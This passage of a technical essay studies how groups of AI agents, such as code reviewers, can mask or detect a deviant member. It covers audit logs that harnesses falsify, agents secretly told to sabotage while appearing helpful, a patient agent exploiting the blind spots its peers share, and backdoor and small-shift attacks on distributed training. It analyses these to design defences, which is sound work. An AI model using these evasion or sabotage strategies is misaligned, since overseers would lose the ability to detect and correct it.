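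The looser form of the combination, a quorum followed by ordinary audits, is more useful against bad judgement. The quorum blocks most of D's wrong approvals and also records them. If D approves a change that A, B and C reject, an engineer can examine the change and decide who was right. Auditors can therefore use split votes to choose what to check, and repeated, well-founded findings against D can justify replacing it even though no single vote proves misconduct. The engineer still has to examine the code, because a lone dissenter is sometimes the only reviewer who noticed the problem. The auditors also need to sample some unanimous approvals, since a flaw that all four reviewers missed won't produce a split vote.

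## How much deviation can be observed and attributed

Every form of detection, from a proof of guilt to a falling reputation score, starts with something another party observed. An engineer who examines D's split votes can therefore act only on the evidence D left. The case for detection depends on how much of D's misconduct others can see and how surely they can trace it to D.

### What messages can prove

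In their 2006 proposal, Haeberlen and colleagues worked out what a detector can find if it sees only the messages that members exchange. They link each message to a history, which lists everything the sender had sent and received up to that point. A member is "detectably faulty" if the messages it sent that affect correct members include one whose history its program could not have produced, or two whose histories contradict each other. It is "detectably ignorant" if a correct member sent it a message that appears in none of its histories. For example, D is detectably ignorant if it acts as though A's request for a review never arrived. Haeberlen and Kuznetsov later generalised these two classes as commission and omission faults.

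Other faults are undetectable in this framework. An attacker may control D without changing its messages, or D may send a forbidden message only to its accomplice C, with no effect on A or B. D's wrong approvals are also undetectable because they break no voting rule.

Civit, Gilbert and colleagues prove in *Crime and Punishment in Distributed Byzantine Decision Tasks* that when messages can take arbitrarily long to arrive, only commission faults are a safe basis for a permanent accusation. Suppose A convicts D without having seen D send anything forbidden. A could have seen the same messages if D had followed every rule and the messages that clear D were still on their way, so the same procedure would also convict an innocent D. The paper also proves that if sound members reach conflicting decisions, more members than the fault bound allows must have committed commission faults, so such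 a conflict always involves misconduct of a provable kind.

Some commission faults are much harder to prove than others. Contradictory votes signed by the same agent are enough to prove a fault. But suppose the rules let D approve a change only after receiving C's test results, and D approves it without them. Civit and colleagues call this an evasion fault. The approval looks normal, and A cannot tell whether D received C's results. D could attach them to its approval as evidence, but C would then have to attach whatever its own message depended on, and the chain of attachments could become very long.

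The solution is to mask evasion faults. Each member broadcasts every message together with the history behind it, and the others ignore the message until they have checked that history. An approval without the required test results then has no effect, so members can break the agreement only by sending contradictory messages. Masking faults this way can multiply the number of messages by the square of the group's size. The method for producing proof of guilt therefore relies on masking for the faults that are hardest to prove.

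### Why silence is harder to prove than a lie

Withholding a message is harder to attribute than lying in one, because it leaves no signed evidence. If agent A reports that agent D's vote never arrived, D may have withheld it, the network may have lost it, or A may be lying. *Accountable Liveness* (Lewis-Pye, Roughgarden and co-authors, 2025) shows when a group can still assign blame for a decision that misses its deadline.

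How much deviation can be observed and attributed depends on f, the number of deviant members out of n, and x, the largest share of any long period during which the network may fail to deliver messages on time. A protocol that also keeps the usual one-third guarantee can assign blame only if f is less than n/2 and x is less than 1/2. But a suitable protocol can provide proof of conflicting votes under any network delays, even if all but two members are deviant.

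Their protocol works in rounds, each with a leader. When a round produces no decision, each member publishes a list of the members it blames. While the network is reliable, sound members never blame one another. If the leader is sound too, every sound member blames the same deviants, who make up at least a third of the group. A deviant leader can prevent both a decision and this agreement on whom to blame, so the protocol groups rounds into periods long enough that each will probably include a sound leader.

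Sound members are in the majority, so a majority can blame a sound member only during an unreliable period. Fewer than half the periods are unreliable. Any member that a majority blames in more than half of all periods must therefore be deviant.

This simple test never convicts a sound member, but deviants can escape it by taking turns being silent. The protocol therefore first discards periods with suspicious patterns of blame. It keeps a period only if a majority blames at least n/3 members in it and, in at least half the periods, a majority also blames at least n/6 of those members. Every reliable period passes, because two sets of n/3 deviants drawn from fewer than n/2 deviants must share at least n/6. An unreliable period can pass only if a majority blamed at least n/6 deviants in it.

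At least one deviant must then fail the test. More than half of the remaining periods are reliable, and at least n/3 deviants are blamed in each of these. At least n/6 are blamed in each of the others, so the average is at least n/4 per period. Since there are fewer than n/2 deviants, at least one of them is blamed in more than half of the periods.

A refined version of the test identifies more deviants. If a group of 100 prepares for up to 40 deviants, a failure to decide exposes about 34 of them when the network is always reliable, and about 27 when it is unreliable a third of the time. No protocol of this family can guarantee exposing more in the second case.

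Intuitively, the limits are one half because at that point the records may not show who is at fault. If two equal camps each report hearing nothing from the other, the records look the same whichever camp went silent. A sound member whose connection fails half the time can also look just like a deviant that is silent half the time.

Four reviewers are too few for this method. One silent reviewer cannot stop a quorum of three, and two silent reviewers are half the group, so the other two cannot outnumber them. The smallest group that benefits has five members and a quorum of four. Two silent members can then block every decision, but the three sound ones can outnumber them in assigning blame. The task is easier if the team's code-hosting service collects the votes, because its log shows that D's verdict never arrived. The log still may not show whether D, its operator or an overloaded model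 provider was responsible.

### Replaying an agent that gives different answers

When D does send a verdict, an auditor could try to check it with PeerReview's replay test. But a reviewer that is working correctly can fail that test, because a language model normally chooses each word at random from a set of likely ones.

Logging the random choices, or the seed (the number from which a program derives them all), lets the replay reuse them, but the operator can choose a convenient seed. Suppose D's model wrongly approves a certain bad change in one run out of ten. An operator who wants the change merged could repeat the review with new seeds until one run approves it, with a 90% chance of success within 22 attempts. The operator would then log only that run, and the replay would match it.

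*CSAR* (Backes, Druschel and colleagues, 2009) addresses this problem by generating random numbers together with a proof that the member produced them correctly, so the member cannot select the ones it likes. An auditor can check past numbers without being able to predict future ones, which matters if a member uses them to decide, for example, which records to inspect. The technique would not be enough by itself for language models, because an operator could get a different review from the same random numbers by changing a few words of the prompt. The group's rules would have to specify the exact prompt as well.

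Exact replay also requires the same model running in the same way. Du and Chen (2026) achieved this in *Audita*, a system for auditing groups of agents after an accident, by using openly available models, fixed versions of every tool, and a server that handled one request at a time. Handling several requests together can change the order in which the server adds numbers, and the resulting rounding differences can change the output. Many teams use models hosted by another company, so they control neither the server nor when the company changes or withdraws the model.

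With a hosted model, an auditor can still repeat the review many times and count how often the result is "approve". If only 2 of 50 runs match D's logged approval, that is a reason to investigate but not proof of guilt, because a sound reviewer will sometimes produce a one-in-25 result.

Even a perfect replay is of limited use against a deviant model. It can reveal that D's operator substituted another model, altered the prompt or invented the output. But if D's own weights (the numbers set by training) make it approve missing permission checks, the replay will produce the same approval. PeerReview could treat the reference copy as correct by definition, but here the reference copy is the agent under suspicion.

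### Who writes the record

Auditors who cannot replay a run have to rely on its record. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes what a useful record requires. The record must show what the agent did and in what context, including failed attempts and approvals. It must also let an auditor decide whether the agent complied with each rule, trace who was responsible, and confirm that nobody has altered the record. One missing field can make this impossible. For example, if D must run the permission tests before approving a change, and the log omits the time of the tests, an auditor cannot tell from the rest of the log whether D complied.

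Keeping such records adds little delay. Nian and colleagues cite Aegis, a firewall that intercepts an agent's tool calls, checks them against policy and signs a record of each decision. Across 1,000 calls, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and less than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. A language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to produce a single response. Aegis records which agent made each call, but not always the chain of agents that led to it.

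A signature shows that a record has not changed since someone signed it, but not that the record was true. An agent's harness, the program that runs the model and carries out its tool calls, usually also writes the log. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found none with a record that an outsider could check without trusting the harness. They then gave one harness a hash chain and made it write false records, leaving out a reply from the model in 14 runs and adding a sentence the model had never produced in another 14. The hash chain was valid in all 28 runs.

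PeerReview is less vulnerable to this because each message has two parties, and the recipient holds a signed commitment to the sender's log. When D's harness records the output of D's model, there may be no independent witness.

Records can also be wrong without any intent to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts only one tool call per reply. When a model sent several, the harness rejected the reply, prompted the model for another, and recorded neither the rejected reply nor the prompt. In one set of 28 runs, 19 of the saved records lacked replies rejected for this or one other reason, and nothing in those records indicated a gap.

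Even careful reading of an agent's records can miss that they have been altered. Dai and colleagues ran five harnesses on 14 programming tasks and gave the records to three language models and a panel of people. The models correctly named the software fault the agent had worked on in 74% to 91% of runs, but they were much worse at noticing when the experimenters had changed one item in a record.

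| Reader | Altered records called altered | Unaltered records called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Human majority of three | 37% | 10% |

The experimenters had refined the alterations until another strong model could not tell which of the two copies was altered, so cruder tampering would be easier to spot. The models also overestimated the share of their citations that had support beyond the agent's own statements, by 18 to 55 percentage points.

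Keeping a second record outside the harness's control worked far better. Dai and colleagues placed one logger between the harness and the model, and another where the harness starts processes and changes files. A simple program compared the loggers' record with the harness's own. In a test with rules fixed in advance, the program found 64 of 66 alterations and reported no invented or rewritten material in 84 unaltered records. It flagged 15 of those 84 for missing material, and SWE-agent had in fact dropped tool calls in all 15.

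The outside record helped even when the experimenters made a harness report a failed test as passed, both to the model and in the log. The record of the model's messages contained the same false result, but the other logger had captured the test's exit code, which revealed the false report in all 11 runs where a test had failed.

This is a strong result for signed logs, but it has limits. The outside record has only the exit code for a run's last tool output, because the harness never sends that output back to the model. Whoever operates the loggers could also rewrite the records, although the model provider's copies can expose this. In the test, the provider's copies of all 708 model calls matched. A more fundamental limit is that even if a perfect record of D's review showed the files D opened, the tests it ran and the reasons it gave, an auditor would still have to judge whether those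 reasons justified the approval.

### Finding the agent responsible for a failure

The Who&When benchmark (2025) tests whether language models can use the full transcript of a failed multi-agent run to identify the agent and the step that caused the failure. It contains 184 logs of such runs. Among the initial methods, the best at identifying the agent was correct in 53.5% of cases, and the best at identifying the step was correct in 14.2%.

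Later results are better but still well short of proof. When Du and Chen ran the benchmark's methods on Qwen2.5-72B, the best identified the agent responsible for the failure in 51.1% of cases and the step in 33.7%. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reports that DeFA outperformed the other methods in DeFA's own comparison on the benchmark. DeFA traces a failure backwards through a graph of dependencies between events.

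Improving agents' logs may help attribute faults more than improving the methods used to analyse them. Shah and Kathrotia argue that ordinary logs miss the points where information moves, such as when a harness summarises a long conversation, saves something to memory or passes a task to another agent. For example, a summary might drop the instruction "never remove permission checks", and the agent that later removes one would appear to be at fault. Their system records the source and destination of each piece of information at every transfer.

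Shah and Kathrotia tested their system on 120 runs with faults they had introduced. It found the exact step responsible in 98.3% of them, compared with 10.8% using a standard tracing format and 16.7% using a log of tool calls. Without the records of where each piece of information came from, accuracy fell to 48.3%. These figures aren't comparable with the Who&When results, because they designed both the records and the faults, and each fault occurred at a point that the records covered. The experiment still shows how much of the difficulty can come from missing data.

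Many failures also have more than one cause. If D approves a bad change and a fifth agent merges it without the required check that the tests passed, either of them could have prevented the harm. Du and Chen found that in 58.7% of the Who&When logs, an agent with a checking or coordinating role stayed silent through the decisive error but was not the agent the benchmark labelled as responsible.

In Audita, agents sign each message and cite the earlier messages that prompted it. To handle shared causes after an accident, Audita changes one or more of the agents' actions and replays the run to see whether the harm still occurs. It then grades each agent's causal involvement and checks separately whether the agent broke a duty that the operator had declared in advance. An agent is culpable only if it both contributed to the harm and broke a duty.

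Du and Chen tested this on a team that solved school mathematics problems, with a planner, three solvers, an agent that combined the answers and a verifier. They measured the total difference between the responsibility each method assigned and the true responsibility. The error was 0.159 for the version of Audita that does not need the correct answers, 0.223 for Shapley values (a method from game theory for dividing credit) and 0.589 for a language model acting as judge. The definition of true responsibility was close to Audita's own, which probably helped it. The judge was also at a disadvantage because it could name only one culprit, while more than one agent shared the blame in nearly all of these failures.

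Audita's resistance to framing is perhaps more useful to a group that might expel someone. In 600 simulated incidents, deviants with valid keys arranged events so that an innocent agent really was a cause of the harm. For instance, a deviant might issue a harmful command only when the innocent agent has sent a certain message. Audita recorded the innocent agent's involvement every time but never classified it as culpable, because it had broken no duty.

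These guarantees cover only what agents do on the recorded channel. When the experimenters moved 31% of the agents' coordination off that channel, Audita missed some of the responsibility but did not assign it to anyone else. The calculation time also doubles with each additional possible cause, reaching one second at about eight causes.

Sometimes no log survives, as when someone copies a team's report into an email. Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, propose giving each agent a secret key that slightly changes its choice of words. An auditor who holds all the keys can then work out which agent wrote each part. *Auditable Agents* reports that the method attributed 82% to 87% of the text correctly in groups of four to six agents. It assumes that the agents cooperate, so a hostile D could write without its key. It also identifies authors rather than errors.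 When names were removed from failure logs, it helped find the responsible agent in only 21% to 24% of cases, though other methods managed at most about 4%.

### Sound procedure and hidden intentions

D may leave a complete record, follow every declared duty and still approve a bad change. Du and Chen prove that an auditor who relies on the record alone cannot deal with every such case. If honest agents sometimes make mistakes, no test of conduct can both clear every agent that did its duty and catch every wrong answer that caused harm. A test that did both would have to determine the right answer itself, which in code review means reviewing the change again.

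A second review can show that D was wrong, but not whether D was honest. Suppose D writes that the permission check was redundant because another service performs the same check. A careless reviewer might believe this and a hostile one might use it as a plausible excuse, but the record would be the same in both cases. D's stated reasoning could help if it reflected what led to the approval, but a hostile reviewer that expects someone to read its reasoning has a motive to write something else.

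In *Who's the Mole?*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested how much damage such agents can do and how easily others can identify them. The researchers gave one agent in each group secret instructions to harm the group's work while appearing helpful. This agent might argue for a plausible but inferior answer, shift the discussion to a slightly different problem, present invented facts as common knowledge, or waste time with needless detail. All the agents ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model by current standards.

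In groups that discussed each question as equals and then voted, arguing for inferior answers reduced accuracy from 85% to 73% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Shifting the problem reduced success on programming tasks from 84% to 51%. Wasting time barely affected accuracy, but it made the group process 68% more text on MMLU.

Xie and colleagues' detector, AgentXposed, builds a personality profile of each agent from its messages, tracks changes in it, and then asks the agent questions based on a police interrogation technique. They scored it with the F1 measure, which combines the share of accusations that were correct with the share of deviants found, and is 100 for a perfect detector. AgentXposed scored above 89 against openly malicious agents in groups with a central coordinator. Its scores against the four hidden strategies ranged from about 65 to 81 across group structures.

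Agents that wasted time were the hardest to find. In groups of equals, the detector caught only 56% of them, and about a quarter of its accusations were wrong. Accountable liveness would not help much either, since these agents reply to every message on time. For example, a version of D can delay a merge by repeatedly asking for one more test.

The experiment used weak models for both the deviants and the groups they joined, so we can infer little about current systems from the exact scores. Stronger models might make better investigators, but they might also hide their intentions better. Xie and colleagues' deviants did not know about the detector. A strategic D that expected the interrogation could prepare for it, so the detector would probably score lower against it.

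### Masking deviation that nobody can see

Masking requires none of this evidence, which is a major advantage over detection when a deviant agent can hide its intentions but the other agents can still outvote it.

A quorum limits D to one vote, but it doesn't limit how many other votes D can change by persuasion. In the experiments of Xie and colleagues, groups of equals talked before they voted, and one deviant still did a great deal of harm. In one test with a single deviant that shifted the problem, accuracy on programming tasks fell from 56% with three agents to 31% with six, although a larger group should find it easier to outvote one member. Reviewers who want the protection of a quorum should therefore record their verdicts before they see anyone else's.

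Even with separate verdicts, D can do some harm without breaking the quorum's guarantee. Suppose each sound reviewer independently misses a given flaw 10% of the time. A flawed change merges if at least three of the four reviewers approve it. If all four are sound, about 3.7 of every 1,000 flawed changes merge. If D approves everything, only two of the other three need to miss the flaw, and about 28 in 1,000 merge. A single deviant, which the group's fault bound allows, therefore makes bad merges more than seven times as common.

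Masking alone would let this continue indefinitely. A reviewer that approves everything is easy to detect, because it soon builds up a long list of split votes. A subtler D might approve 20% of flawed changes instead of a sound reviewer's 10%. The group would then merge about 6.4 in 1,000 flawed changes, still 70% more than with four sound reviewers, and D's individual mistakes would look like any other reviewer's.

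An auditor could find this D only by collecting many results. Suppose the auditor gives a reviewer 100 changes with known flaws and accuses the reviewer if it approves 16 or more. This test would catch the subtler D about 87% of the time and wrongly accuse a sound reviewer about 4% of the time. The auditor doesn't need to know D's intentions, but does need 100 changes whose flaws are reliably known and which D cannot tell apart from ordinary work.

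While nobody notices D, the harm that remains depends mostly on the other three reviewers. If A, B and C miss flaws independently and D approves everything, 28 in 1,000 merges are bad. If A, B and C always missed the same 10% of flaws, the figure would be 100, and replacing D with a reviewer who also missed those flaws would not lower it.

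## Whether agents fail independently

Reviewers that miss the same flaws protect a group little better than one reviewer would. This is consistent with the theory of masking, which allows up to f faulty members to collude but requires that no more than f are faulty at once. Under the 3f + 1 bound, a group of seven with a quorum of five tolerates two faulty members, so the guarantee would hold even if D and one accomplice coordinated every vote. If members fail independently, a team can use their individual error rates to estimate the chance that more than f will be faulty at once. If they share a model, training data, instructions or tools, a single cause can make most of them wrong together, exceeding f without any collusion.

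He and Yu wrote in *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) that classical Byzantine fault tolerance assumes independent failures. In a later paper, *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026), they correctly say that Byzantine members may coordinate or collude. Independence is a reason to believe that the bound on the number of faulty members will hold, but it is not part of the bound.

### Honest votes for a wrong decision

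The later paper opens with an example in which several AI validators consider a request to give a deployment account write access to a production system. They all examine the same evidence, and each follows the voting rules, answers on time and signs only one verdict. Enough of them approve, and the group grants access that crosses a security boundary. Because the members of this quorum followed the protocol, He and Yu call it "honest". They call a wrong judgement by a rule-following member an epistemic fault.

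There is a proof that a protocol can meet all its guarantees about agreement and still approve a bad change. This can happen even with no Byzantine members, if enough validators make the same mistake.

They also prove that no method of counting votes can rule it out. Suppose A, B and C approve a change that removes a permission check. The change is safe if another service performs the same check and unsafe if none does. The signed votes are identical in both cases, so a rule that looks only at who voted and how can't let the safe change through without also letting the unsafe one through. A guarantee therefore needs either a limit on how many members make the same mistake or evidence besides the votes.

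Adding copies of one model does not provide that limit. If an event makes every copy approve the same bad change, and there are enough copies to reach the quorum by themselves, a bad approval is at least as likely as that event. The table below assumes that each reviewer misses 10% of flaws. In its last column, all reviewers miss the same 3% of flaws and miss the others independently.

| Reviewers | Quorum | Flawed changes merged per 1,000, all misses independent | Flawed changes merged per 1,000, some misses shared |
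|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 3.7 | 31 |
| 7 | 5 | 0.18 | 30 |
| 10 | 7 | 0.009 | 30 |

Going from four reviewers to ten makes bad merges about 400 times rarer if the reviewers' misses are independent, but makes almost no difference with the shared misses.

### Choosing a quorum that allows for shared mistakes

He and Yu add two numbers to the usual fault bound. The first, e, is the largest number of rule-following validators that wrongly approve the same bad change. The second, u, is the largest number of rule-following validators that reject a good change, abstain or answer too late. Suppose two of ten validators are Byzantine and u is 1. The quorum q must then meet three conditions.

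| Requirement | Condition | If e = 3 | If e = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad changes cannot reach the quorum | q > f + e | at least 6 | at least 8 |
| Conflicting decisions cannot both reach it | q > (n + f)/2 | at least 7 | at least 7 |
| Good changes can reach it | q ≤ n − f − u | at most 7 | at most 7 |

When up to three rule-following validators wrongly approve together, only a quorum of seven works. A quorum of seven also works when up to four do so. With up to five, no quorum works, because it would have to be at least eight to keep bad changes out and at most seven to let good ones through.

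Adding an eleventh validator would solve the problem, with a quorum of eight, only if that validator does not share the mistake. If it does, e rises along with n, so the smallest safe quorum and the largest usable one both go up by one and the gap between them stays the same.

The condition on conflicting decisions does not include e, because a mistaken validator that follows the rules still votes only once. A designer who treated mistaken validators as fully Byzantine would need 3(f + e) + 1 members, which is 16 instead of ten when f is two and e is three.

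By the same conditions, four reviewers with a quorum of three can tolerate one deviant and one wrong approval, but no wrong rejections. Six reviewers with a quorum of four can tolerate one deviant, two wrong approvals and one wrong rejection.

Finding e and u is the hard part. Both are statistical limits that the group may exceed with some small probability, and they apply only to the kind of work they were measured on. If a team tries 300 known-bad changes and the number of wrong approvals never exceeds its chosen e, it can be 95% confident only that the number would exceed e less than about 1% of the time. He and Yu recommend measuring again whenever a model, tool or data source changes. Their figures for committees are hypothetical, so the paper shows how to calculate quorums but gives no evidence of what e is in practice.

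Correlations between pairs of members are not enough to work out how often all the members of a group err together. For example, three reviewers can each err half the time, with no correlation between any two of them, and all err together either a quarter of the time or never.

### Programs written separately

Engineers faced this question long before language models, in N-version programming. Several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority output. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests, and Knight and Leveson then ran every version on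 a million more.

Six programs never failed, and the least reliable succeeded on 99% of the tests. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if failures were independent, and on two tests eight programs failed at once. Although the programmers worked separately, about half the faults found involved more than one program. For example, some programmers forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. The paper attributes the shared faults to gaps in the programmers' knowledge of geometry and numerical analysis rather than to the specification. In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault had occurred at both universities.

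*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs that five coding agents wrote in three programming languages, using various models. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. The most common mistake was to compute the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

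Voting still helped. The average number of failures fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. However, one very bad program accounted for more than half of all the single-program failures, and voting is good at removing an outlier like that. Nearly every group that failed did so on about 419 tests, which suggests that voting removed most of the unusual mistakes but not the common one.

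*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the theoretical benefit remains in practice, using 12 mostly older models and 224 programming problems. A majority vote among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%. This was 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and only 24% when all five programs came from one model. Changing the prompt made little difference. Failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, where a second opinion would be most useful. No combination of models beat the best single model.

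### How many votes a panel of models is worth

Reviewing is closer to judging than to writing programs, and shared errors are common there too. Statisticians can express their effect as a number of effective votes. If n judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, the panel is worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. As n grows, this approaches 1/ρ, so a panel with a correlation of 0.4 can never be worth more than 2.5 independent votes.

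*SynthAVE* (2026) applies the formula to 21 combinations of model and prompt that checked product data. Their average correlation was 0.36, so they were worth about 2.6 independent votes. The correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so using different families helps but still leaves the agents far from independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges were worth 2.18 votes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten judges were worth 3.51 votes and reports that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors.

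Effective votes describe how noisy a panel's average is, but a quorum depends on the chance that many members are wrong together. In the nine-judge experiment, all nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas less than one would be expected if their errors were independent.

Models that are wrong often choose the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models both missed a multiple-choice question, they gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions they both missed, so using both would have added almost no diversity. When two newer models both missed a question about Colombian law, they gave the same answer 87% of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models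 Know Colombian Law?* (2026). In that study, a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. Part of that loss comes from giving weak models an equal vote.

Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models share more of their errors, even when they come from different companies. Mistakes in the benchmark's answer key could explain some of this, since good models would agree on the correct answer and be marked wrong. A higher correlation also doesn't necessarily mean a higher risk. If four reviewers each miss the same 2% of flaws, 20 in 1,000 flawed changes merge, fewer than the 31 in the earlier example. Better models can therefore make a group safer even if adding members helps less.

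*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu) describes a system designed to reduce shared errors. It chooses validators from different model families, gives them different roles (such as security auditor or database administrator), weights their votes by measured reliability, and lets some of them veto a change. In a test on 500 synthetic changes to cloud infrastructure, the full system approved 0.3% of the unsafe ones, compared with 18.5% for a single agent checking its own proposal and 21.0% for a panel built on one model.

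The gap between 0.3% and 21.0% overstates the value of diversity, because the one-model panel used a compact model while the full system could also use stronger ones. Further tests leave that value unclear. Removing diversity of models and roles raised unsafe approvals to 6.9%, yet giving every validator a generic role raised them to 14.8%, results that are hard to reconcile. In a simulation that made the validators' failures fully correlated, the system approved 8.4% of unsafe changes.

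### Auditors with the same blind spots

Detection seems to have an advantage here, since one correct auditor can expose a fault however many other members are faulty. But an auditor built on D's model may miss the same flaws as D. Adding auditors therefore has the same limit as adding voters. If ten auditors each missed 10% of bad approvals independently, all ten would miss only one in ten billion. That calculation can be misleading because errors may not be independent, as with the nine judges who were all wrong on 5.1% of items.

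Kim and colleagues tested this by grading models against the answers of another model, the judge. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever its own answer was the same. This overrating was often greater for models from the judge's own company. Judges also underrated models more accurate than themselves, because they marked correct answers as wrong on questions they had got wrong themselves.

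For a group that expels members, the second error may be worse. Suppose an auditor checks 100 changes, ten of which contain a flaw it cannot detect. B cannot detect the flaw either and approves all 100, while C rejects the ten flawed ones. The auditor counts C's ten rejections as mistakes. Under the Beta rule, B scores 0.99 and C 0.89, so the group gives less weight to the only reviewer that caught the flaws and might eventually replace it with another copy of B.

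Proofs of guilt from signed logs are safer, because whether two votes contradict each other doesn't depend on which model checks them. But if every reviewer misses a flaw, there are no contradictory votes and no split vote to alert an auditor, so masking and detection can both fail on the same change.

### Checks from outside the group

He and Yu prove that a rule based only on votes cannot guarantee correct decisions unless it also assumes a fixed procedure for determining whether a change is valid, a trusted verifier, independent evidence, or a justified limit on wrong approvals. A masking group needs such a check before a change merges, or a measured limit on wrong approvals that it can build into the quorum. Auditors in a detecting group need something similar, but they can also learn from later events, such as a security incident, if the group can accept the harm done in the meantime.

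The best protection against a missing permission check is probably an automated test that requests customer records without permission and blocks the merge unless the system refuses. This works even if all four reviewers are wrong. However, tests can miss rare faults. Every program in the coding-agent experiment had passed 200 random tests, but a fault that appears in 419 of a million tests has only an 8% chance of appearing in 200. If the reviewers' own model also writes the tests, it may leave out the same cases it overlooks in review.

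A mathematical proof can cover every input, but it only shows that a program meets a specification. Ron and colleagues found that some of their programs failed because the specification was ambiguous about how to compare angles. A proof based on the wrong reading would have verified the faulty programs as correct.

The most direct way to measure shared errors is to give reviewers test changes with known flaws, which can also expose a subtle D. Counting how many reviewers approve each change gives the masking group an estimate of e. The flaws need to come from real incidents or from people, since a model is unlikely to generate flaws that it cannot detect.

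People are the remaining option for judging whether a risk is reasonable, and their errors seem to overlap less than those of models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models, and cites earlier research that found 0.1 to 0.3 to be typical among human forecasters. Neither number measures how often people and models make the same mistake, which is what matters when a person checks a model's work. A person who reads only the reviewers' summary of a change is likely to miss whatever the reviewers missed.

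All these measurements describe ordinary work, but a strategic agent can choose its cases. If D knows what A, B and C overlook, it needs no accomplices. It can wait for a change with that kind of flaw, or propose one, and the others will approve it in good faith. He and Yu warn that an average error rate gives no protection against an adversary who picks the cases after studying the validators. D could study them by doing its job, since it learns a little more about what the others miss from every vote it sees.

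## Whether a patient agent can outlast the checks

Patience can help D in two ways. D can deviate so little each time that nobody can tell its conduct from ordinary disagreement, and let the effects add up. This works best against checks that ignore past conduct. D can also review well until the group trusts it and then abuse that trust, which works best against checks that rely on past conduct.

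### Small deviations that add up

Trimming extreme reports limits how far D can shift each estimate, but it doesn't limit the total shift across many estimates. If D raises the trimmed average by half an hour on each of 200 changes, the team schedules 100 extra hours of testing.

Researchers have studied this problem most closely in distributed machine learning, where many computers, called workers, train one model together. In each round, every worker trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the new parameter values to a server, which combines them into the starting point for the next round. Because training takes many rounds, a worker that shifts its values slightly in each one can change the model substantially.

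*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) attacked three filters meant to prevent this. One was a trimmed mean. Another, Krum, uses the values from the single worker closest to its neighbours. The third, Bulyan, uses Krum to choose a set of workers and then trims their values. The attack kept its values within the honest workers' normal spread, whereas the filters' designers had assumed that an attacker would need to send values far from the honest ones.

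Suppose 24 of 50 workers are corrupt, and the honest values for some parameter have mean μ and standard deviation σ. The corrupt workers all report μ + zσ. They can control the median if two honest workers report even higher values, because that makes a majority of 26. Baruch and colleagues calculate that z can be as high as 1.75. This seems too high, since on average only about one of the 26 honest workers would be above that point. With a z of about 1.4, two would be, and the experiments used values of 1.5 or less. The corrupt workers don't need to see the honest workers' data because they can estimate μ and σ from their own.

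On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the model reached 59.6% accuracy without an attack. When a fifth of the workers shifted every parameter by one standard deviation, accuracy fell relative to that baseline by 45% with the trimmed mean, 52% with Bulyan and 66% with Krum. Plain averaging lost only 28% because it diluted the corrupt values with those from all the honest workers, but it offers no protection against a single huge value.

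The attackers could also plant a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when an input contains a particular trigger. In a test on handwritten digits, 24% of the workers trained the model to classify any image with a bright square in one corner as a zero. With each of the three filters, the backdoor worked at least 99.9% of the time. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than one percentage point, so someone who watched only overall accuracy would probably not have noticed the attack.

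Code review has a similar weakness. D could approve a long series of changes that each widen access to customer records only as much as a sound reviewer might accept, so no single vote would look wrong. The team could find the problem by regularly testing the whole system against a fixed list of who may see what, which would measure the total effect of the changes.

### Using a record of past rounds

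Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proved that better filters cannot solve the problem if they look at each round separately. Their result covers any rule whose output would stay the same if the workers swapped names between rounds. On some problems, such a rule leaves an error of at least the order of

δσ²/μ,

where δ is the faulty share of workers, σ² is the variance of honest updates, and μ here measures how sharply curved the problem is. More rounds of training do not remove this error. Within one round, a small deliberate push looks the same as honest noise.

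The remedy is to have each worker send a running average of its updates, known as momentum. If gₜ is a worker's update in round t, it sends

mₜ = (1 − β)gₜ + βmₜ₋₁,

which averages over roughly the last 1/(1 − β) rounds. Honest noise mostly cancels out over time, while a steady push does not. For example, suppose honest updates have a standard deviation of 1 and D adds 0.5 to each of its own. In a single round, this is easy to miss. In a simple average of 100 rounds, the standard deviation falls to 0.1, so D's push is five standard deviations and an ordinary filter can limit it.

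This is still masking, because the server does not have to decide who is faulty. But unlike most masking, it works only if the faulty members stay the same. Karimireddy and colleagues show that if different workers can be faulty in each round, the same limit applies to every method, including those that use information from earlier rounds.

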